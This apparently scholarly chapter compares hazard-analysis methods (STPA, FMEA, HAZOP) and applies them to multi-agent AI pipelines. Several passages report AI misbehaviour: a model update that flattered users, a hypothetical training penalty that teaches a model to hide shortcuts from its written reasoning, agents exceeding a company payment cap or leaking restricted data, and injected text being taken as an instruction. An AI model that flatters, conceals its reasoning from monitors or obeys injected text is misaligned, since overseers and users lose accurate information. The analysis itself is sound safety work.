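The first claim therefore fails here too, while the second holds for both methods, since each found hazards that the other missed. The kinds of hazard were also similar. Software was involved in 8 of the 11 hazards found only with STPA and in 5 of the 8 found only with FMEA. Interactions between components were involved in 2 of the 11 and none of the 8. Leveson would predict this difference, but it rests on only two hazards. STPA had a clearer advantage in explaining causes, as its list of causes in Sulaman's study was more detailed and regularly included problems such as delayed messages. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that neither method was enough to find all the hazards and that the two complemented each other.

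Each method had only one analyst, so the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry, and Sulaman had about five in research. Two people using the same method might also have produced lists that overlapped by only half.

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they missed from the overlap between two catches, and it gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. On the combined list of 30, STPA accounts for 22 and FMEA for 19, with 11 in common. FMEA thus caught half of what STPA caught. If it also caught half of all the hazards there were, the total is

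22 × 19 / 11 = 38,

which leaves about eight that neither analyst found. This assumes that a hazard found by one analyst was no easier than average for the other to find. Obvious hazards are easy for everybody, so the true total is probably higher.

### Accidents as an answer key

A past accident can supply part of the missing list of real problems, as it did in the nuclear plant experiment that Leveson reports.

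In an MIT master's thesis, *A Systems Theoretic Application to Design*, Balgos (2012) applied the idea to a machine that analyses patients' blood. Foreign material had settled on one of its sensors and kept ions from reaching the membrane, although the membrane itself was in perfect condition. A calibration after each sample could have exposed the problem, but the machine reported results before the calibration had finished because waiting would have doubled the turnaround time.

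The manufacturer had carried out an extensive FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures by severity, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the analysis. Engineers, scientists and business staff had identified just under 70 system-level hazards, but Balgos could link only four of them to the accident. One was that the membrane might degrade, but nobody had listed the possibility that something might block a healthy membrane. Balgos's own analysis listed inadequate transfer of ions to the membrane from any physical, chemical, biological or electrical cause, which would include a blockage.

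The comparison is a good example of an accident without a failed part, but a poor test of STPA. Balgos used CAST instead of STPA and already knew what had happened. Balgos argues that CAST's fixed set of questions removes hindsight bias, but that is hard to accept, because an analyst who knows the outcome still chooses where to look and how to word the findings. Balgos also examined only about half of the control loops, and only for one hazard. "Inadequate transfer of ions" is broad enough to match almost any fault in the sensor. If such a loose match counts, the FMECA should also get some credit for its entry about a sensor failing to calibrate after a sample.

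Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues to be the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team works through a design and asks what would follow from deviations such as "no flow". An expert team did this for a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation, and came up with 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a seal gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Qualified STPA analysts later studied the same system using only design information from before start-up, and without knowing about the fire. Both methods found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the researchers saw the biggest difference in the issues that the HAZOP had not adequately considered.

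This design avoids Balgos's problem with hindsight, but it has a less obvious bias. The test used a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something, and judged both methods on whether they found it. The HAZOP was therefore bound to fail, while STPA could pass. Any fires that the 436 actions prevented could not be counted, because they never happened. The same bias affects the blood analyser comparison, and any other that uses a system which had an accident after passing an older method's analysis. A fairer test would choose systems before looking at their accident records, or include some where something went wrong after an STPA analysis.

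Much of the remaining evidence comes from people close to the method. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's authors or people involved in its development did the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. They describe one comparison on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, in which the STPA analysts found 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. In another, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the analysts concluded that STPA had found every cause in the existing fault trees as well as others.

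Leveson has the opposite complaint about published comparisons with HAZOP, which is that the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly, and the systems are often very simple. Both complaints are reasonable. The people who know STPA best are the most likely to use it well, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. In many comparisons, somebody also has to judge whether two differently worded findings match. The STPA experts' results support the second claim, that STPA finds real problems that other analysts have missed. The first claim needs support from people with no stake in the answer, and neither the Stuttgart students nor Sulaman and Beer provided it.

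### Google's experience with software

Google began training its staff in STPA in 2021, with a class of 40. The company's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have since used it on systems made entirely of software. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe one case in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article.

Google gives many of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody of the pending change. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

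In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action is that the rightsizer reduces a quota below what the service requires. This can happen when the rightsizer works as designed but receives wrong feedback. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the program that adjusts the quotas. They understood less well how each service's usage was calculated, which involved several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic.

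The same weakness turned up elsewhere. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers design the control path with care but spend little or no time on the feedback path. On one system, a control structure with only four boxes showed that a controller lacked information it needed for its decisions. Google's engineers normally use data-flow diagrams, which can have more than 100 boxes and do not distinguish commands from feedback. Showing where feedback is missing seems to be STPA's most useful contribution at Google, and it does not require completing all four steps.

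Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether the analysis of the rightsizer came before the outage, so the case works better as an illustration than as evidence that STPA predicts outages. They also say that Google's engineers have used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many systems. By their account, each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks, and together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios that the company could deal with before they caused an outage. That is little effort if the scenarios matter. But the article does not estimate how many of them would have led to an outage, and neither it nor Google's overview of the work, which lists conference talks from 2025, reports whether outages became rarer. The work also had no comparison group, and a few weeks of close attention from experienced engineers might have exposed some of the missing feedback whatever method they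 used.

The number of scenarios a method finds is a poor measure of how many accidents it prevents. Suppose one team lists 300 scenarios, three of which would have caused an outage in the next ten years, and another team lists 20 that include the same three. If both teams deal with everything on their lists, they prevent the same three outages, but the first team has 15 times as many scenarios to work through.

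Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) write in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* that analyzing a large project, such as helicopter operations or self-driving vehicles, can produce up to a few thousand requirements. The results often include duplicates and items nobody can act on. For a project on electric air taxis with the UK Civil Aviation Authority, they developed a way to rank the requirements. Experts score each one, with a weight of 0.4 for the kind of remedy, 0.3 for whether existing regulations already cover the problem, and 0.15 each for cost and time. A computer then varies the scores slightly, perhaps 1,000 times, to test whether the ranking is stable. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts misjudged the scores or the weights are poor.

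STPA has also been hard to teach. Holthaus reports that a two-day workshop on control structures was too short for people to learn how much detail to include. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half of those who registered for the first one came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

### Would another analyst find the same things?

The choice of detail affects the results as well as the training. Two analysts who draw different control structures will examine different control actions and may find different hazards. Sulaman and colleagues cite the safety researcher Felix Redmill, who thought that every stage of risk analysis involves judgement and that two analysts with the same information would very likely reach different results. Parts of STPA leave less room for judgement. Two people who start from the same diagram and context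 variables should fill in the tables in much the same way, though they may choose different variables to begin with.

Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the braking study measured how much two STPA analyses of the same system differ, because each system had only one. Sulaman and colleagues suggest repeating their study with teams of three or four analysts for each method. Having at least two teams use the same method would be especially useful, because if two STPA teams agreed on only half of their hazards, an overlap of half between STPA and FMEA would not be evidence that the methods differ.

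### Language models as analysts

STPA involves a lot of tedious listing, and researchers have tried giving this work to language models. An early case study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), used ChatGPT. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool that divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For every control action in that structure, the program creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but it can still leave a control action out of the control structure.

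Tetteh and colleagues tried five AI models on an emergency brake for cars, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With up to four unsafe control actions for each control action, 183 requires at least 46 control actions, while 45 could come from 12. Much of the difference may therefore come from how finely each model divided up the system, a choice that Google's trainees also found difficult. The count does not show whether the longer list is more thorough or just more repetitive.

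Each model produced fairly consistent counts across runs. The researchers repeated the analyses for four of the models with two other random seeds, and in 11 of 12 cases the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of its mean. Runs with similar counts may still have different findings, but the choice of model clearly made much more difference than chance did.

Comparing the findings was harder. An early version of the tool matched them by their labels and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Its replacement ignores common words such as "the", divides the number of words two findings share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and accepts a match at 0.4 or above. "Late brake command" and "delayed braking signal" would score zero because they share no words. When the researchers used another language model to match findings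 by meaning, agreement between models rose by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of finding. A study of human analysts would face the same problem, since its measure of repeatability would depend heavily on what counted as the same hazard.

Tetteh and colleagues also describe errors that such tools can make, such as citing a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or writing a constraint too vague to test ("the system should be safe"). The team wrote 21 rules against such errors and tested them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 2, the mean safety score rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

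The researchers then had the tool analyse itself and checked whether the results mentioned eight further safeguards, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together mentioned all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version mentioned three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is what limits the analysis. This is plausible, but both pairs' instructions already contained the eight safeguards, so the stronger pair did not have to discover them. The scoring was also a keyword search, which counts the right words whether or not the reasoning is sound. In an earlier run, the fullest set of rules seemed to lead the models to mention all eight, but that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings. The weaker pair then mentioned six safeguards with no rules and only three with the full set.

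## Interaction accidents in systems built from AI models

Perrow based his theory on industrial plants. It applies to AI only where systems of AI models are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Before it was common to connect language models to one another, several authors argued that such systems already had both properties or soon would.

### Complexity and coupling

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI systems already had both properties. Many algorithms are opaque, so operators infer what is happening inside them from their outputs, much as the crew at Three Mile Island inferred the water level in the core. Many also act too fast for a person to intervene, especially in financial markets and on battlefields. Maas repeated Perrow's warning that safety devices, in this case monitoring software and automatic fail-safes,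 add parts that can fail unnoticed. But he made an exception for decisions that pass through a slow human organisation, such as a court, which has time to notice that a risk score is biased before anyone goes to prison.

Drawing on the rival studies of high-reliability organisations, Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that an AI and the people around it must together be highly reliable, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. His example is the South Wales police's face recognition software, which over 15 public events found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff could cope with that if they had time to check every alarm, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do so in an armed confrontation. Dietterich's point is about organisations, but his example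 also suggests that coupling depends on the setting rather than the model, since the same program is more tightly coupled to a shooting when an officer has no time to check the alarm.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, thought that AI was highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems piped models together. However, they also said that many language applications were pipelines of models. Their evidence for complexity included GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence because Perrow did not count size as complexity. Their better argument was that older machine translation systems worked in separate steps with a check after each, while a single neural network has no such checkpoints. By that argument, a pipeline may be easier to understand than one large model doing the same job, if somebody reads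 what passes between the steps.

Pipelines of AI models are now common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that already run AI agents, meaning language models that plan, act through software tools and observe the results in a loop. These agents increasingly deal with the agents of other organisations, which causes some failures that no single organisation's controls can address. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report, also warns that a new version of one model can change how the whole system behaves.

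The hypothetical clinic has two of Perrow's marks of complexity, although its pipeline is linear on paper, with three models working in a fixed order. Information about the patient is indirect, because the checking model receives only the summary. Understanding of the process is also limited, because nobody can fully predict what the summarising model will leave out.

Coupling depends more on what the clinic does with the result. The models finish in seconds, but the clinic can run them again, replace one, or hold the plan until a doctor has read it. That slack disappears if the last model's approval sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy. Bianchi and his co-authors recommended a confirmation screen for such cases, which is a simple way to loosen the coupling, at least while people still read what they confirm. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising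 a system also reduces coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising does the reverse. Perrow's conclusion therefore applies to some AI pipelines and not to others, and the people who connect the models have considerable influence over whether it applies to theirs.

### Three different problems

Talk of "cascades" in AI systems tends to run together three problems that need different remedies. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, separate two of them: an error in one agent that disrupts the agents depending on it, and harm that emerges although each agent behaves as intended. A further problem is that models with the same base or similar training data may make the same mistake. All three could happen in the clinic:

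| Problem | In the clinic | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An error passed down the chain | The first model copies a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg, and the other two rely on it | Check the summary against the records |
| Errors that coincide | The drafting and checking models both learned the same outdated guideline | Check the plan against a current guideline |
| Harm from outputs that are each correct | The summary leaves out an old allergy to stay within half a page, and the plan follows the summary | Require the summary to include allergies |

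Only the missing allergy is a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense. The miscopied dose starts with a component failure. The outdated guideline is a shared cause, like the power cut that disables two sensors at once. It would do harm even if the two models didn't communicate.

### Sorting failures by cause

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) is the best-known attempt to count such failures. They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. System design accounted for about 44% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and poor checking of the result for 24%.

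The headings mix failures of individual models with failures of interaction, so these figures do not show that individual models cause few of the failures. The largest category under "misalignment between agents", at about 13 of the 32 percentage points, is an agent whose action does not match its own reasoning, which requires only one agent. "System design" includes agents that disobey the stated requirements of the task, at about 12 points, which is a component failure. The classification shows where a developer might intervene, but it does not measure how often a system failed although every component met its specification.

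People also disagree about causes when they have the whole record. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds each chose a main category for every failure from four adapted from Cemri and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 74% of cases, all three chose the same step as the earliest at which somebody could have intervened. Any precise share of failures "caused by interaction" therefore deserves some suspicion.

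### How errors grow or die out

An error in the middle of a run often does no harm. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended with a right one. Of the successful debates, 91% also contained at least one error. These are the shares of debates with each kind:

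| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |

The last row is less informative than the first, because a debate that contains an error and ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. The first row shows that reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups, so something other than their presence separated success from failure. Many failures appeared in the second round, just after the models had seen one another's answers. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them very small, and stronger ones may defer to each other less.

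In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how far an error will spread. They ran the same question through a group of agents twice, once normally and once with a planted error. For several kinds of error, another model scored from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. The researchers used these scores to estimate how each agent combines the differences in the messages it receives and how much of the combined difference it passes on.

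The simplest case is a line of *n* agents, each of which passes on a fraction *m* of the difference it receives. If the original difference is *d*, what is left at the end is

*d* × *mⁿ*.

With three agents, an eighth of the difference survives when *m* is 0.5, and nearly three quarters survives when *m* is 0.9. If an agent reads the outputs of several earlier agents, the contributions along all the paths add up, so an error can still arrive at full strength even if each agent weakens it. Yu and colleagues do the same calculation with matrices, which can represent one kind of error turning into another.

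Tests of the method covered six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes and debates, with three base models from the Qwen family. Its predictions of which conditions would be most susceptible to a planted error had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A statistical model that predicted the final effect directly had a correlation of 0.47. This fits the modest reading of Leveson's claim that safety is emergent, because most of the ranking could be predicted from the agents and their connections together, but not from the agents alone. The scores measure how much a planted error changes the final answer, not how often the system fails.

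Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow their mathematics from epidemics. Let *β* be the rate at which an agent adopts an error from another agent it is connected to, and *δ* the rate at which agents correct errors. Let *ρ* be the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, which in a group where everybody reads everybody is simply the number of other agents. An error spreads at first if

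*βρ* > *δ*.

In such a group of five, *ρ* is 4. If the agents correct 20% of errors in each round, an error spreads once the adoption rate exceeds 5%. In a strict one-way chain *ρ* is zero, so an error can reach the end but can't keep growing, because there is no loop. The fitted curves closely matched the observed spread, but in one of the two versions of the model the fitted correction rate was often zero. The fit is therefore better evidence about the shape of the spread than about how often agents correct each other.

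A business simulation in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) resembles the clinic more closely. In one example, a finance manager tells a meeting that they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. One model summarises the meeting, another updates the customer database, and eventually an email goes to the customer. In the first round, 137 of 146 summaries misstated how tentative such remarks were, but only 3 misstated whether there had been a decision. Of the 150 database entries that followed, 43 got the decision wrong.

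Nearly all of the summaries would have passed a test that checked only whether they reported the decision correctly. The lost caveat caused errors one step later, when another model had to decide what the remark meant. The workflow caught the error before it reached the customer in 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared at a handoff. Even so, about a quarter of the final emails wrongly stated whether somebody had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

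### Models that make the same mistake

Adding a second model as a checker helps less if both models tend to be wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would match a third of the time. A pipeline that flagged disagreements would then catch two thirds of the questions both models got wrong, compared with 40% when their wrong answers match 60% of the time.

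Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a checker from another company may therefore help less than a developer would hope, and the benefit may shrink as models improve. Better models also make fewer errors, so the total number that go undetected can still fall.

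The debates support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Teams made up of copies of one model had more recovery failures than mixed teams. Pitre and colleagues suggest that the copies share blind spots, but they did not measure shared errors directly. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, while giving the agents documents to consult cut it from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

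Similar models can also cause harm together even when none of them makes an error. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which trading agents on an electricity grid behave as a herd and make the market volatile. Each agent's trade might be sensible if the others were not making it too.

### Harm from permitted actions

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that even perfect alignment of every model cannot prevent failure "when feedback, topology, and collective incentives dominate behavior". Under that condition, the models' own good behaviour by assumption no longer decides the outcome. Experiments are needed to establish whether such conditions arise in practice.

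Ma and colleagues ran a test in which five service agents dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company also capped the total at $40 a quarter. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each payment could be within the agent's own limit. The test covered ten models with six runs each, and the number of runs that exceeded the cap ranged from two to six per model.

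Whether this was harm from correct outputs depends on what the agents' specification was. The agents had the compensation policy and could look up the customer's earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform, they looked less often and paid more. Every agent met its specification if that was to stay within its own limit, but if it was to follow the company's policy, the agent whose payment went over $40 failed. The large differences between models suggest that the agents' diligence mattered as well as the system's structure. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by using a wider category than Leveson's. They define an interaction failure as a broken company-wide rule to which an interaction contributed, whether or not anyone was at fault.

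In another of their tests, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of someone who was not entitled to all of it. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist never asked what the person was allowed to see, though it could have. Once the request included the person's permissions, the same model released no restricted information in 20 runs. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in seven, but it supports Leveson's practical argument, because changing what passed between the agents made a large difference without any change to the agents.

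All of these figures come from test questions and simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, says that interactions between agents add to the risks but that evidence from deployed systems is limited. Two recorded cases help test the concepts, although neither involves a pipeline of language models.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the crash report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed its classification several times. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions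 whenever the classification changed, so it never identified her steady movement across the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for one second, a delay Uber had built in to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. At 40 miles (64 km) an hour, a car covers about 18 metres in that time. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted sooner, and it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations simulated by the manufacturer. Uber had switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. The operator in the driver's seat, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone.

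The tracking software, the braking delay and the disabled automatic braking all worked as Uber had specified. The operator, however, failed to watch the road as the job required, and the National Transportation Safety Board named that failure as the probable cause. The crash therefore combined a component failure with an unsafe interaction between components that worked as specified, as the Black Hawk shootdown did.

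The missing provision for pedestrians can fairly be called a design error, because it was dangerous whatever else the car did. The term fits the other choices less well. A one-second delay is tolerable in a car that recognises hazards early, and discarding the tracking history is less serious in a car that can brake at once. Switching off the Volvo's brakes was defensible only if Uber's system or the operator would brake instead. An engineer reviewing each of these choices separately could have found a reason for it. A reviewer looking for interactions would also check how the safety of each choice depended on the others.

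### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

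The components here are changes to the training, and by OpenAI's account each met the standard set for it. The finished model also did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users, but no test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. This fits a pattern that *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds in older disasters. The paper accepts that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification, but argues that people often knew of the hazard beforehand and did not act on it.

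Interaction is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI's evidence does not establish it. People tend to like being agreed with, so the ratings alone could have produced the flattery. In that case, a single badly chosen reward would be the cause, and "design error" would describe it better. OpenAI could settle the question by training a version of the model with each of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations of the three changes and measuring the flattery in each version. If flattery appeared only when the changes were combined, that would show that they interacted. The most obvious remedy, testing the finished model for flattery, would have worked whether or not they did.

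### A misplaced training penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, but a mistake in the settings penalises it for writing about them instead. The model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while taking as many as before.

The training algorithm would have made penalised outputs rarer, as it is designed to do, but the settings would not have met their specification, so something would have failed. The resulting model's reasoning would be a worse guide to its behaviour. This would be closer to a hazard, and would be an accident only if it led to a loss.

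Putting the penalty in the wrong place is dangerous because the developer uses the model's written reasoning as feedback, and the penalty changes that feedback more than it changes the behaviour, like trying to warm a greenhouse by adjusting the thermometer. The obvious remedy is to check the settings, but the same thing could happen if a developer applied the penalty on purpose, with every setting correct. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, a rule that developers would not have reached by checking the settings alone.

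## Drawing a control structure for a pipeline of AI models

An analyst who uses STPA has to decide which parts of a system control which. On a train this is easy, because the door controller gives commands and the doors move. In a pipeline of AI models, most of what passes between the parts is text, and it is often unclear whether a piece of text is a command, a report or neither.

### A prescription-refill service

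Consider an invented service that renews prescriptions. Patients write in to ask for a medicine they have taken before, sometimes many years before, and four language models deal with each request:

| Model | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The patient's message | The patient's name, the drug and the dose |
| Summariser | The patient's full records | Half a page of medical history |
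| Approver | The extracted request and the summary | "Approve" or "refuse" |
| Checker | The decision and the summary | "Confirm" or "reject" |

When the checker confirms an approval, the order goes to a pharmacy. A human pharmacist compares a random 2% of the approvals with the patients' full records.

Under its instructions, the summariser must put recent events first and stay within half a page. Like the first model in the clinic, it may therefore omit an old allergy, such as a dangerous reaction to an antibiotic 20 years ago. The other models would then let the antibiotic through, even though each model had met its specification.

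Now suppose that the service handles 10,000 requests, that 100 of them come from patients with an old allergy to the drug they want, and that the summary omits the allergy in 30 of these cases. The approver refuses the other 70. A checker that worked independently of the summary and caught 90% of the wrong approvals would leave

30 × (1 − 0.9) = 3.

This checker reads the same summary as the approver, so it leaves all 30. On average, the pharmacist's sample would include

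30 × 0.02 = 0.6

of them. The chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. More often than not, the pharmacist would get through the whole batch without seeing any sign of the problem.

The checker could still do well in testing. If its developers gave it decisions that contradicted the summary, it might catch 90% of them. That figure would be accurate for such decisions, but it would not apply to the 30 dangerous approvals, because none of them contradicts the summary. Models with similar training may share errors, but this checker would miss those approvals even if it compared every decision with the summary correctly.

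### The constraint that nobody was assigned

In the four steps of STPA, the analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies the unsafe control actions and then identifies the loss scenarios. For the refill service, the main loss is harm to a patient. Two hazards are that the service approves a drug that the patient's records show to be dangerous for them (H-1) and that a patient goes without a medicine they need (H-2). Including H-2 prevents the analyst from addressing H-1 by having the service refuse every request. Reversing H-1 gives the safety constraint that the service must not approve a drug if the patient's records show it to be dangerous for them.

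The analyst then draws the control structure and gives each part its responsibilities, which Leveson and Thomas advise checking for gaps. One way to do this is to list what has to happen for the constraint to hold, and to write beside each item who is responsible for it:

| What has to happen | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The service identifies the right patient and drug | Extractor |
| Every relevant allergy in the records reaches the decision | Nobody |
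| The service refuses a drug if the summary shows an allergy to it | Approver |
| The service stops an approval that contradicts the summary | Checker |
| Somebody finds wrong approvals that got through | Pharmacist, for 2% of approvals |

The omission shows up as a constraint that the developers didn't assign to any model. They defined each model's task by its own input and output, but this constraint links the records, which only the summariser reads, to the approver's decision. As with the Mars Polar Lander, testing each part against its own specification would miss the problem.

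An analyst who overlooked the gap would have another chance to find it in the next step. The unsafe control action is "The approver provides an approval when the patient's records show an allergy to the drug [H-1]." The context must describe the patient's actual state, as far as the records show it. If the analyst wrote "when the summary shows an allergy," the approver would never take that action, and the analysis would miss the 30 dangerous approvals. Leveson and Thomas have analysts consider the size of a command as well as whether a controller gives it. An approval includes a dose, so the approver could also approve the right drug at ten times the correct dose.

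The last step is to explain how the unsafe approval could happen. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a controller's process model can go wrong: the controller receives incorrect information, it misreads or ignores correct information, the information arrives late or never, or the design does not provide it. Here the allergy is in the records but never reaches the approver. Leveson and Thomas also warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback is missing. The approver does this when it assumes the patient has no allergy because the summary does not mention one.

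The service's owners can now assign the constraint in several ways. They could tell the summariser to list every allergy, whatever its age. This is easy, but it may conflict with the half-page limit, and a language model may not always follow the instruction. They could give the checker the full records, which would leave 3 wrong approvals if it then caught 90% of them. Or an ordinary program could copy the allergy list from the records straight to the approver. That would work for every allergy on the list but miss any that a doctor had mentioned only in a letter.

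The same program could make better use of the pharmacist, who now reads up to about 200 approvals, of which an average of 0.6 are dangerous. If all 100 allergies were on the patients' lists, flagging each approval of a listed drug would give the pharmacist exactly the 30 dangerous approvals. The pharmacist could also decide whether an old entry was a mistake, which matters because a wrong refusal can also do harm (H-2).

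This example was invented to contain a flaw, so finding the flaw does not test STPA. An experienced pharmacist might have spotted it in a minute, and an FMEA team could have listed "summary omits an entry" as a failure. The example is more useful for checking whether a pipeline has the features that STPA relies on. Leveson and Thomas's worked example, the wheel brakes of an aircraft, has all of them.

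### Controllers, commands and data

When the aircraft lands, an automatic controller applies the brakes if the pilots have armed it. The pilots can also brake by hand or switch the controller off. Sensors report how fast the wheels are turning and whether the aircraft's weight is on them. The controllers and their order of authority are clear.

In the refill service, the approver controls what the pharmacy dispenses, the checker can block an approval, and the pharmacist can overrule both in the few sampled cases. Nobody controls the summariser while it runs, but its developers control it beforehand through their instructions, and the model's supplier does so through training. The diagram should include the developers and the supplier, so that somebody is responsible for what the summariser leaves out.

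Tetteh and colleagues drew a control structure for their own hazard-analysis tool. Its controllers are the language model, a program that validates the model's output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls when a report may leave the system, and an on-call engineer. One hazard they found is that the tool emails a report that still contains validation errors. A system built around a language model can therefore have identifiable controllers, if the analyst also examines the components around the model.

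Commands are harder to separate from data in the pipeline than on the aircraft, where the brake command and the wheel speed are different signals with fixed meanings. In the pipeline, both may be English sentences. A patient might write "my doctor has already approved this", the extractor might copy the sentence into the request, and the approver might take it as an instruction. Tetteh and colleagues list a similar hazard, someone tampering with the description of a system to steer the tool's analysis of it.

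The service can repair much of this by using fixed fields for the drug, the dose and the decision, and having an ordinary program reject anything else. The summary is harder to reduce to fields because a medical history may contain something nobody thought to make a field for.

### A chain without loops

A critic could object that the refill service has no control structure to draw. Leveson and Thomas define a control structure as a system of feedback loops, but the service is a one-way chain in which the extractor and the summariser supply the approver, the approver supplies the checker, and no feedback returns. The summariser gives no orders, so an analyst who looked only for unsafe control actions would skip the one model that causes the problem. On this view, an ordinary data-flow diagram would serve just as well.

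One reply is that any output the next stage must follow is a control action, whatever its format. If the extractor outputs "amoxicillin, 500 mg", the approver has to decide about that drug and dose. A confirmed approval commits the pharmacy to dispensing the drug. The summary is almost as binding, because the approver has no other evidence about the patient. The analyst can therefore write "The summariser provides a summary without the allergy when the records show one [H-1]" and treat it like any other unsafe control action.

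This reply works for the drug name and the approval but is less convincing for the summary. The summary describes the patient, and the approver makes the decision, so the summary is more like the train's smoke sensor, which can cause the door controller to act but does not control it. If everything that influenced the next stage counted as a command, every arrow in the diagram would be a command, and the diagram would no longer show which component makes each decision.

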